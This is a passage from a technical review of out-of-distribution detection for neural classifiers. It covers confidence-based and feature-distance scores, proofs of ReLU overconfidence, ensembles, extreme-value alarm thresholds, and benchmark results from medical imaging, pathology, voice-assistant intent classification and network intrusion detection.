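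The differences between scores are small compared with the errors that remain. The best pairing of network and score accepted 64% of the mislabelled images at the 95% threshold. Vision-language models did better when Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them names of things outside the 1,000 classes and flagged images that matched those names instead. The best of these models accepted 51% when given about 20 related names per class, written by a language model. It accepted only 6% when given the correct names of the 522 unfamiliar classes, which no real user would have in advance.

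## Proofs and constructed cases of failure

Proofs and constructed inputs can isolate what makes a detector accept one unfamiliar input and reject another. Benchmark results don't show this because they are averages over the images researchers collected. Someone with a finished classifier also needs to know which failures a better detector can fix and which require retraining.

### Certainty far from the training data

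Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks makes predictions with nearly 100% confidence on inputs far enough from all the training data. These networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They can also contain fully connected and convolutional layers, max or average pooling, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. All these operations are linear or piecewise linear, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logits are z = Vx + a, where the matrix V and vector a are fixed.

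The theorem's one condition is that no region's V has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this very weak, because a normally trained network should violate it only where its output is constant. Under this condition, for almost every input x, the top softmax probability of αx approaches 1 as the factor α grows. The proof has three steps:

1. As α grows, αx moves outward along a straight line from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and enter it again later. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some α the line stays in the same one.
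2. In that outermost region, class k has the logit α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is its row of V. Because the rows differ, a single class has the largest v_k·x for almost every x.
3. The gap between this class's logit and any other is α times a positive number, plus a constant. It grows without limit, so the leading class takes all the probability.

Suppose a three-class network has a = 0 in the outermost region, and an input there gets the logits 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying the input by 5 multiplies the logits by 5:

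| | Original input | Input multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | 10, 5, 0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| KL(p‖u) | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| KL(u‖p) | 0.31 | 3.91 |
| Energy score | 2.41 | 10.01 |

The second input is five times as far from the origin, yet it looks more familiar by every score in the table. Its KL(p‖u) is close to the maximum of 1.10. Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays the effect, since a larger α cancels the division. Adding a second threshold to flag very confident outputs wouldn't help with entropy, because many ordinary inputs also have an entropy near zero. It might help with the energy score, which keeps growing past the values that familiar inputs reach.

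The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, but pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues tested it by multiplying random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. After they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images. Many of these images must have been nearly blank, because a factor of 28 pushes more than 95% of the values in uniform noise past the maximum.

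Tabular measurements, such as blood values, often have no fixed range. Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe a proof by Ulmer and Cinà (2021) that, under certain conditions, scaling just one variable can make a ReLU network classify an input with full confidence.

Several remedies don't change the classifier. Checking the range of each input value catches the most obvious cases. Azizmalayeri and colleagues add a term for extreme activations to a detector's score, which raised the AUROC of the MSP by 45.6% on average over five tabular data sets with such scaled inputs. Detectors that divide the features h by their length, as SPADE does, can't use the size of the features to detect these inputs.

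Preventing high confidence far from the training data requires a different network or different training. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks give nearly uniform outputs there, because each logit is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training points. For ReLU networks, they propose a training method called ACET. For each noise image, ACET finds a nearby image that the network classifies more confidently and trains the network towards a uniform output on that image.

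ACET reduced the share of overconfident answers on the rescaled noise from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for house numbers. The theorem still applies to these networks, though the median factor for CIFAR-10 rose from 8 to 45. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. The AUROC of the CIFAR-10 network's confidence rose from 0.850 to 0.981 with house numbers as unfamiliar inputs, but went from 0.856 to 0.852 with CIFAR-100 photographs, so training on noise didn't help with unfamiliar objects that look much like the familiar ones.

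### Ambiguous labels and unfamiliar inputs

Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) showed in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection* that a detector using entropy can also make the opposite error, flagging familiar inputs as unfamiliar because they are ambiguous. Their data set, Dirty-MNIST, adds many digits with several plausible labels to MNIST. Even a good classifier should split its probability on a digit that looks equally like a 4 and a 9, however much training data it has.

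Researchers call uncertainty about the label of an ambiguous input aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of relevant training data epistemic. A single output doesn't separate them, but an ensemble of networks, trained separately on the same data, can:

entropy of the average output = average entropy of the outputs + disagreement

The average entropy measures ambiguity, and the disagreement measures how far the networks' answers differ. An invented case with two networks shows the difference:

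| | Scrawl between 4 and 9 | Unfamiliar symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, "4" and "9" | 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% |
| Network 2, "4" and "9" | 50%, 50% | 0%, 100% |
| Entropy of the average output | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy | 0.69 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.69 |

The first network's output has high entropy for the scrawl and zero entropy for the symbol, so a detector that uses only this entropy would reject the familiar scrawl and accept the unfamiliar symbol.

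Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, turn this into a general result. Suppose several networks' averaged outputs have about the same entropy for two inputs, but the networks disagree more about one of them. The mean of the networks' individual entropies equals the entropy of their averaged output minus their disagreement, so it is lower for that input, and at least one network must give that input a lower entropy than the other. If disagreement is a good sign of unfamiliarity, any such network ranks the two inputs the wrong way round, and someone with only one classifier can't tell whether theirs does this.

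An experiment on choosing training data shows how strongly an entropy score can favour ambiguous inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five that a score rated as most uncertain, from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Accuracy reached 70% at 240 training images with a density score based on the features, but peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy. The pool was deliberately extreme, but many ordinary ImageNet photographs are also ambiguous because they show objects from several classes. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared only these with the unfamiliar images of ImageNet-OOD, the output scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

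The remedy is to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately. An ensemble does this but requires training several networks. Mukhoti and colleagues instead keep the softmax entropy for ambiguity and fit a normal distribution to the penultimate features of each class. A low density under these distributions signals an unfamiliar input. Fitting them needs one pass through the training data and no retraining. For their best results, however, they also trained the network with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. The table gives AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

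| Unfamiliar images | Entropy of one network | Density, with spectral normalisation | Entropy of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.4% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The single network's entropy worked fairly well, probably because CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous images. Entropy's weakness would matter more in a hospital or on a road, where ambiguous cases are common.

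### When training runs differ

Disagreement between networks in an ensemble also suggests that any one of them may be unreliable. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 five times with different random seeds and tested them on images of house numbers. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the AUROC of entropy averaged 88.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across runs. In some runs, the networks gave highly confident labels to house numbers, which resemble none of the ten classes. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points.

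On house numbers, entropy beat the MSP by 0.2 points on average, far less than the variation between runs. Comparing scores on one trained network therefore can't establish how they would rank on another. Testing several scores on the same networks removes some of this noise, but five runs are too few to estimate how often training produces a badly overconfident network.

Zhan and colleagues propose a different loss. It divides the probability of the correct class by the sum of the probabilities which that class receives across the whole training batch:

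−log [ p(y_i | x_i) / Σ_j p(y_i | x_j) ]

Here x_i is a training image, y_i is its label, and j runs over the images in the batch. Making the network more confident in a class for every image no longer lowers the loss. With this loss, the AUROC on house numbers rose to 94.9% and the standard deviation fell to 1.3 points. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the comparison within the batch suppresses confident answers on unfamiliar inputs. This explanation is indirect, since the batches contain no unfamiliar images. The older Brier loss, which penalises squared errors in the probabilities, did almost as well, with an AUROC of 93.8% and a smaller standard deviation of 0.5 points.

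Both losses require retraining the network. Someone who cannot retrain it can only check its scores on several kinds of unfamiliar input before relying on them.

### Whether the scores measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that these failures share a cause that a better formula cannot remove. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, but its training doesn't require those features to separate these classes from everything else. Their objection to the MSP, which measures doubt about the label, therefore also applies to feature distances, which measure only whether the features are unusual.

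The clearest example is a network trained on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then shown dogs. The features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur and a face are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network did not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Near OOD inputs are hard to detect because they share the features on which the classifier relies, and the features in which they differ may be missing from the network. Output scores have the same problem, because the logits are calculated from the features.

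Output scores can fail even when unfamiliar inputs don't look like the training images. For example, they could not separate ImageNet photographs from pictures of striped textures. In a wider comparison of 14 ImageNet models, the MSP, maximum logit, energy score and entropy had an average FPR95 of more than 60%.

Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer's 2022 familiarity hypothesis gives a narrower account of the mechanism, in which detectors based on deep classifiers respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A photograph of an unknown animal would look unfamiliar because it activates few of the familiar features. The same animal standing next to a familiar dog could pass because the dog activates those features. The hypothesis would also explain why feature size was useful in GradNorm's original ImageNet tests. It fits less well with the networks on which GradNorm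 did worse than guessing, where unfamiliar images probably had the larger features.

Li, Lu and colleagues estimated how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar features directly. No real detector could do this, because it would need the unfamiliar inputs in advance. They treat the remaining errors as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, the error was still above 5% even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is too strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, but the result is still a useful estimate of how hard the problem is.

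In a second experiment, restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But with a vision transformer, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plant and animal photographs. A trained network may therefore contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but using it well requires some knowledge of which inputs to expect.

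Li, Lu and colleagues find similar limits in the usual remedies:

- **An extra class for everything else** requires retraining and works only when the training outliers resemble the later ones. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice.
- **Outlier Exposure**, which trains towards uniform outputs on outliers, improved detection of most new classes. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes in a changed style.
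- **Estimates of epistemic uncertainty** shrink as the familiar data grow, because all plausible networks come to agree. With unlimited familiar data they would vanish, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist.
- **Larger pretrained networks** learn more of the missing features, but slowly for near OOD inputs. Using one means replacing the classifier.

The third objection describes a real limit, but it doesn't rule out using ensembles with ordinary amounts of data, where Mukhoti and colleagues found they worked well.

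A poor result on near out-of-distribution inputs may come from a flawed test set rather than the detector, so the test set needs checking first. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes test sets that label a class "unfamiliar" although the network was trained on it, which means the class is also in the familiar data used to fit the detector. Rebuilding the test with a class the network was not trained on fixes this.

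### The practical defence

Some researchers want a detector to catch wrong answers, whatever their cause. For that purpose, it should flag a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, because the label may well be wrong. Uncertainty about the label is then close to the right quantity to measure, which fits the benchmark results, where probability scores were the best at finding a classifier's own mistakes. But these scores still miss the wrong answer when a cat–dog classifier confidently labels an airplane.

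Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, therefore use two scores. One is an OOD score, and the other, usually the MSP, estimates whether the classifier has labelled a familiar input correctly. The system accepts an answer only if both scores pass their own thresholds. Their measure of success, DS-F1, balances the share of accepted answers that are correct labels of familiar inputs with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts with the correct label.

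On the OpenOOD benchmark, adding a post hoc OOD score to the MSP notably improved results for far OOD inputs but helped little with near ones. Part of any gain is automatic because DS-F1 uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, and the second threshold can always be set so low that it has no effect. An operator without examples of unfamiliar inputs can't find that pair. Adding the second score requires no retraining, though Li, Sha and colleagues also propose a training method for a more reliable network.

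The defence has less support outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) tested post hoc detectors on models that predict properties of materials, in 264 settings. Distance-based detectors were the strongest family, but their average AUROC was only 0.553, even when the best one was chosen for each setting. The benchmark also used the detectors' scores to choose which predictions to withhold. The scores closed at most 37% of the gap between withholding at random and withholding the worst predictions first. These models predict numbers, so the result provides little evidence about entropy or the MSP, but it shows that unusual features can predict errors poorly.

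### A classifier of artificial life

A classifier with high accuracy on a test set can still be certain of wrong answers. *Can AI Detect Life?* (Gupta and Adami, 2026) demonstrated this with Avida, a simulated world in which short computer programs can copy themselves. Programs are built from 26 instructions, so there are about 5.4 trillion programs of length nine. An earlier exhaustive search had found that 36,171 of them replicate, so the right answer is known for every possible input.

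Gupta and Adami trained a small network on 80% of the replicators and an equal number of random non-replicators. On the test set it was 99.97% accurate, with two false positives and no misses. They then ran 1,560 automatic searches, which changed one instruction at a time and kept each change that raised the network's confidence that the program was a replicator. All the searches reached practically 100% confidence within 150 queries, but none ended at a real replicator. The final programs typically differed from the nearest replicator in three or four of their nine instructions, so the network had apparently learned a rough pattern without the exact rule.

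The test produced two false positives among 3,618 random non-replicators, a rate of about 0.06%. At that rate, the set of all possible programs would yield about three billion false positives, or more than 80,000 for every real replicator. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two errors, but it explains the outcome of the searches.

Random changes had a much weaker effect than guided ones. A random walk of the same length reached an average peak confidence of 19% to 29%. The experiment therefore supports a claim about inputs selected for high confidence, but is weaker evidence about inputs that arrive by chance.

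Gupta and Adami did not test an OOD detector. One based on entropy or KL(p‖u) would have accepted the final programs, because the network classified them with certainty, which gives the most familiar score possible. It is unclear whether a detector based on feature distance would have flagged them. The training examples of non-replicators came from the whole space of programs, so the final programs belong to a class the network was trained on. By the usual definition, they are closer to misclassified inputs than to unfamiliar ones.

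The study was motivated by the search for life on other planets, where a false alarm would have serious consequences. Gupta and Adami acknowledge that programs only loosely resemble chemical measurements and that their result only suggests a weakness in classifying such measurements. They also write that all machine learning methods share this weakness, which goes beyond their evidence. Of the seven kinds of classifier they tested, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was the hardest to fool. Its average peak confidence was 41% from uniform starting programs and 75% from random ones, and up to 26% of the searches against it found real replicators. They discuss a recent analysis of chemical traces of life that used a random forest.

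An independent check is the most reliable remedy and needs no retraining. In Avida, running the program shows whether it replicates. Retraining on the false positives from earlier searches could also help, although new searches might find new ones.

### Deliberate evasion

An attacker can also adjust an input until the detector scores it as familiar. Hein and colleagues tested this on noise images. For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC of the confidence score was 0.827 on ordinary noise and 0.035 on adjusted noise, so nearly every adjusted image scored as more familiar than real photographs. Training with ACET raised the AUROC on adjusted noise to 0.999. On photographs altered to mislead the network, it raised the AUROC only from 0.034 to 0.512, about the level of guessing.

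Retraining of this kind protects mainly against changes similar to those used in the training. A guarantee like SPADE's covers any attack below a certain size, but for the image in its example that size was too small to matter. An operator can also, without retraining, limit how often outsiders query the system and withhold exact scores from them. This slows a guided search, but the inputs it would find still exist.

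### How tail models fail

A tail model describes the scores of familiar inputs, so it can't help when unfamiliar inputs get ordinary scores. With feature distances, this typically happens because of feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same part of feature space as familiar ones, as with the dogs that landed among the cats. If a dog's distance to the cats is in the ordinary range, it is below the threshold t where the GPD begins, so the shape of the tail doesn't affect the result.

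Preventing collapse requires a network that keeps different inputs apart. Mukhoti and colleagues look for features f that satisfy

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

for any two inputs, where d is a distance and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The upper limit keeps small changes in the input from having large effects. The lower limit rules out collapse. Spectral normalisation helps with both limits in networks with residual connections. Such a layer computes x + g(x), and if g shrinks every distance to at most a share L, with L below 1, then the layer's outputs are at least 1 − L times as far apart as its inputs.

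In a test with Dirty-MNIST as the familiar data and pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data, the feature densities overlapped for two older kinds of network, LeNet and VGG-16, but not for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. The networks also differ in architecture, so normalisation may not explain the whole difference. On the harder task of separating ImageNet from ImageNet-O, the density score had an AUROC of 59% with a ResNet-50, compared with 51% for entropy. With a VGG-16, both were close to 50%. Inputs with different meanings can also be close together, so the lower limit doesn't guarantee that a dog ends up far from the cats.

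Spectral normalisation requires retraining. If the network is already trained, a detector can instead combine feature densities from several layers, since an earlier layer may contain information that the last layer lacks.

Having too few tail examples also makes the alarm level imprecise. The earlier alarm level for entropy, 1.79, was estimated from 200 excesses for a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If a class supplies only 20 excesses with the same σ and ξ, the standard error of ξ grows from 0.05 to 0.16, half the size of ξ itself. The alarm level then has a standard error of about 0.09. A shift of one standard error in either direction changes the actual false-alarm rate to 0.19% or 0.04%, and the error differs between classes.

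Mislabelled pictures among the familiar data distort a fit more when it uses few data points. In the same example, the fitted tail ended at an entropy of 2.2, so a single mislabelled picture with an entropy of 2.25 would make the fitted tail longer. Azizmalayeri and colleagues avoid a similar problem by basing their cutoff for activations on a high percentile instead of the maximum.

*Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) criticises the field for studying the classifier's uncertainty and ignoring the detector's. A practical check is to refit the detector on random resamples of the held-out data and see which decisions change. Remedies include collecting more familiar inputs, pooling similar classes, or setting the alarm level at the cautious end of its confidence interval. None of these steps requires retraining.

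Familiar data can also drift away from the sample used for the fit, for instance when a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner. If every digit's entropy rises by 0.1 and the alarm level stays at 1.79, the false-alarm rate increases from 0.1% to 0.2%. A rise of 0.3 would increase it to 0.6%. If the entropies fall instead, false alarms become rarer, but the outdated alarm level lets through more unfamiliar inputs than an updated one would. Drift also breaks the exchangeability on which the conformal guarantee depends.

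Refitting the tail on recent inputs restores the false-alarm rate without retraining, if someone confirms that those inputs are familiar. It doesn't restore accuracy if the change has also made the classifier worse. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that for mild changes, such as images from another hospital, a classifier that handles them may serve users better than a detector that flags them. Building such a classifier usually requires retraining on more varied data.

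## Evidence from realistic use, and what deployment costs

Someone who buys a finished system may see only its answers. Refitting a threshold requires the classifier's scores and some familiar inputs, and retraining also requires its weights and training data.

### What each score needs

The table lists what a detector reads for each new input and what the operator has to prepare in advance.

| Score | Read for each input | Prepared in advance |
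|---|---|---|
| MSP | Top probability | Nothing |
| GEN | Highest M probabilities | Nothing |
| Entropy, KL divergences, total variation | All probabilities | Nothing |
| Maximum logit, energy | Logits | Nothing |
| GradNorm | All probabilities and the features h | Nothing |
| KL Matching | All probabilities | Average outputs on held-out familiar inputs |
| OpenMax | Logits | Class averages and tails from the training data |
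| Mahalanobis | Features h | Averages and spread of the training features |
| Nearest neighbour, SPADE | Features h | Stored training features |

Every detector also needs held-out familiar inputs to set its threshold.

A detector can compute entropy outside the classifier if the interface returns the probability of every class. If the interface returns only the top class and its probability, the detector can compute the MSP but not entropy. Suppose a service with 1,000 classes gives its top class 60%. The other 40% could all belong to one class, for an entropy of 0.67, or be spread evenly over 999 classes, for an entropy of 3.44. If the service lists its top five classes, with 60%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2%, the entropy must lie between 1.41 and 1.94. A detector could then decide whether to flag the input unless its threshold fell within that range. KL(u‖p) becomes infinite if even one probability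 is rounded to zero. If the interface returns only a label, the detector can't compute any output score.

The output scores take very little computation. An entropy over 1,000 classes takes about 1,000 logarithms, while a ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion multiplications to produce the output. The computation and memory needed for feature distances vary more. With 2,048 features stored as four-byte numbers, the class averages for ImageNet take up 8 megabytes, and the matrix describing how the features vary together takes up 17 megabytes. A full nearest-neighbour search needs the features of all 1.28 million training images, which take up more than 10 gigabytes. Comparing one input with all of them takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, over half as many as running the network, although approximate searches and smaller samples reduce this.

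A tail model adds only a few stored numbers per tail, and Siffer and colleagues' timings for SPOT show that updating it takes little time.

### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post hoc detectors on three medical classifiers. The first sorts cells in stained tumour tissue into three classes. The second identifies which of ten instruments, if any, appears in a frame from a gallbladder operation. The third separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The near OOD images came from other types of tumour, from operations with other instruments, and from brain scans that showed strokes or tumours or used a different scanning technique. The table gives the AUROC on these near OOD sets.

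| Score | Tissue cells | Instruments | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| OpenMax | 52.8% | 66.0% | 52.6% | 57.1% |
| GEN | 55.5% | 51.6% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| MSP | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
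| KL Matching | 51.5% | 56.3% | 44.5% | 50.8% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The output scores did little better than guessing, and energy did slightly worse. OpenMax, the one method in the table with a fitted tail, was only a few points ahead of them.

GEN and the MSP have the same AUROC on the brain scans because that classifier has only two classes. The second probability is one minus the first, so entropy, both KL divergences, total variation and GEN all rank inputs by the top probability. The choice between these formulas therefore doesn't affect detection for two-class classifiers, which are common in medicine.

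The output scores failed with the instrument classifier because it could be more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for familiar images and 94% for images from robotic kidney operations on pigs. The features of the pig images lay mostly near the grasper class, and the output scores had an average AUROC of only 34% on this set.

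Feature scores were better on average, but ODIN beat two of them on the far sets for the instrument classifier, which show bowel polyps and eye surgery. ODIN reached 72% there, compared with 55% for ViM and 51% for the Mahalanobis detector. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector's much higher results may mislead. It learned how to weight the layers from validation data that included unfamiliar images, and it owes much of its success to early layers that respond to changes of scanner or stain. It did much worse on a set from the same scanner and hospital in which only the type of cell had changed. It may still be useful for detecting new scanners if examples are available for the weighting.

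On ImageNet, scores based on probabilities or logits tended to do better than scores based on features, the reverse of the medical results. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may keep the features of each class closer together. Having few classes also limits the information in the output. With two classes, for example, there is only one independent probability.

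The MSP looks better when the aim is to catch the classifier's own mistakes. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested the MSP and entropy on skin lesions, chest X-rays, cell microscopy and lung nodules. They simulated realistic changes by distorting images and keeping some hospitals, laboratory batches or types of lesion out of the training data. The table gives the AURC, the average share of errors among accepted inputs, so lower is better.

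| Task and change | MSP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, no change | 0.54% | 0.54% |
| Skin lesions, new types of lesion | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| Chest X-rays, no change | 15.3% | 15.5% |
| Chest X-rays, new source | 23.1% | 23.6% |
| Microscopy, no change | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| Microscopy, distorted images | 55.6% | 56.3% |

The two scores tie on skin lesions, where the only classes are benign and malignant. No competing method from the literature beat the MSP across all the changes, although Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the MSP over many runs with random parts of the network switched off, helped on most tasks. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found no advanced score that consistently beat softmax confidence. Bungert and colleagues still conclude that none of the systems is reliable enough for clinical use in general, and the skin-lesion result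 supports them. They also found that one method performed best when the new images came from one clinic but poorly when they came from another, so a successful test at one hospital is little evidence that a method will work at the next.

### A pathology system that can abstain

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on scanned tissue slides. (The first author is not the Zhang of OpenOOD v1.5.) The system cuts each slide into small tiles, discards those with little information about the cancer type, and combines the results for the rest. It uses spectral normalisation and replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Conformal prediction then lets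 it abstain by returning both cancer types instead of one.

TRUECAM changes and retrains the classifier, so most of its results serve here only as a comparison. The exception is the results for the ordinary network that Zhang and colleagues tested alongside it. They used slides from 631 patients with other cancers as unfamiliar inputs. About two thirds of these patients had bladder cancer, which can look very similar to lung cancer. Averaging the MSP over tiles gave an AUROC of 0.876 on the ordinary network and 0.949 on the TRUECAM version. The post hoc score was therefore useful on the ordinary network, but changing the network improved detection more than switching between output formulas usually has.

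In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the probability score did better than the Gaussian process's uncertainty on the original network, but worse on classifiers built on large pretrained pathology models. With UNI, an image model, the uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.967 and the probability score 0.882. With CONCH, a model trained on images and text, the figures were 0.984 and 0.750. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models' richer features make distance from the training data more informative.

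Even the best version of the original network had to reject 39% of familiar patients to catch 99% of unfamiliar ones. Leaving the unfamiliar patients in was worse. In a test with equal numbers of each, the system's answers included the true diagnosis for 48% of patients, instead of the intended 95%. This is roughly the expected result, because neither lung cancer label is right for a patient with bladder cancer.

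The extra safeguards took little computing time. The modified network classified tiles almost as fast as the ordinary one and five times as fast as Monte Carlo dropout. Discarding uninformative tiles cut the work by about two thirds.

According to Vanderbilt Health, the journal version of the study, published in June 2026, adds a sequence of real-world slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong and tissue from organs such as the breast, brain and kidney. These additions bring the evidence closer to practice, but it still differs from a trial in which pathologists receive the flagged cases and researchers track patients' outcomes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had not tested the system with people handling the cases it abstained on.

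### Requests to voice assistants

In *D2U*, Yilmaz and Toraman (2022) ran the most direct test of distance from uniform outputs outside image classification. They trained classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise what a user of a voice assistant wants, such as a weather report or a restaurant booking. The unfamiliar inputs were requests that matched none of the known intentions. If the classifier fails to detect such a request, the assistant carries out a task the user didn't ask for.

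They compared several distances under other names. Their cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the output equals KL(u‖p) plus a constant, and their Bray–Curtis distance equals total variation. They treated entropy, which is equivalent to KL(p‖u), as a competing method. The table gives the AUROC for classifiers trained only on familiar requests.

| Data set (classes) | MSP | Entropy, KL(p‖u) | KL(u‖p) | Total variation |
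|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACID (175) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Banking (77) | 94.9% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| CLINC (150) | 95.3% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| HWU64 (46) | 79.3% | 80.9% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| SNIPS (7) | 95.5% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| TOP (16) | 74.2% | 74.2% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Average | 88.4% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

Using all the classifier's probabilities improved results by nearly one point over the MSP, and the way they were used made little difference. Yilmaz and Toraman report a statistically significant lead for distance from uniform on every data set, but they counted the best of eight distances each time, which they acknowledge may favour their method. Most of the unfamiliar requests also came from a single collection, so the six tests are less independent than they seem.

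The method fails when the classifier is nearly certain of a wrong answer. A navigation classifier, for example, was highly confident about a question on skating rinks in the South Pacific. Training the classifier to give uniform outputs on unfamiliar requests removed much of this overconfidence and raised the AUROC on TOP from 73% to 97%. However, this requires retraining the classifier and having suitable examples of unfamiliar requests.

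### Network traffic, recorded and live

Tail thresholds have a longer history in network security, where alarms must be rare because there is so much traffic. Most of these systems monitor a traffic measurement without using a classifier, so they test the threshold but not the scores. The SPOT experiment on connection requests is one example. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) applies an extreme-value threshold to signalling attacks on mobile networks. In a test with mild simulated attacks added to traffic from four weekdays, the system caught 93.4% of the attacks with no false alarms.

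OpenMax had to be modified before it worked on network traffic. When Qiu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added it to a classifier of network connections in *VAEMax*, it labelled every connection unknown, so they introduced a factor that reduces how much of each logit OpenMax removes. A likely cause of the failure is that OpenMax depends on the overall level of the logits, which can inflate the unknown class's score. The modified version still missed some new attacks, so they added a second detector. Its threshold is the 96th percentile of its training scores, which is an empirical quantile rather than an estimate from a fitted tail.

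*Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) used Weibull tails in a newly trained support vector machine. The ordinary version was more accurate when the test contained only known attacks, but the Weibull version overtook it as the test included more unknown ones. The benefit of a tail model may therefore depend on how often unknown attacks occur. The data set dates from 1999, and the paper describes it as nearly useless for judging detectors on modern networks.

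*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) shows how fragile a simple threshold can be. It audited nine detectors that look for attacks in records of how programs, files and connections interact. Some raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest one from a harmless validation period. As in conformal prediction, this gives a false-alarm rate of 1/(N + 1) for N exchangeable validation scores, so the size of the validation sample determines the rate. When Moon and colleagues used only part of one validation day, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, with the same model and test scores.

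They also found that a reported precision of 93.8% did not describe the alarms an operator would see. One detector raised 994 alarms, of which seven were for items labelled as part of an attack. Precision was high because the scoring rule also credited alarms for items up to two connections away from a labelled one. Moon and colleagues do not claim that the labels are correct, so the number of useful alarms may not be seven. Still, the case shows why an operator should ask for the number of alarms as well as a score.

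Few studies observe deployed systems. *AMON online monitoring* (2018) describes a monitor that was processing more than 10 gigabits per second of live traffic at Merit Network, a network operator, and lists extreme value distributions among its topics. The monitor analyses traffic directly, so it provides no evidence about classifier outputs. The medical, pathology and voice-assistant tests used real images or text but combined familiar and unfamiliar inputs artificially. None of these studies followed a detector based on entropy or another distance from uniform through routine use.

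### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Artificial mixtures hide the effect of the base rate, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs wrongly flags 49,950 of them. GradNorm's FPR95 on ImageNet, the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts at this threshold, is 54.7%. At that rate, it would catch 453 unfamiliar inputs and miss 547. Only 0.9% of the 50,403 flagged inputs would be unfamiliar, and checking them all at one minute each would take 840 hours.

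A better score alone can't solve this problem. Even if the detector caught every unfamiliar input at the same threshold, the 49,950 false alarms would remain, and only 2% of flags would be correct. In a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, however, 90% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

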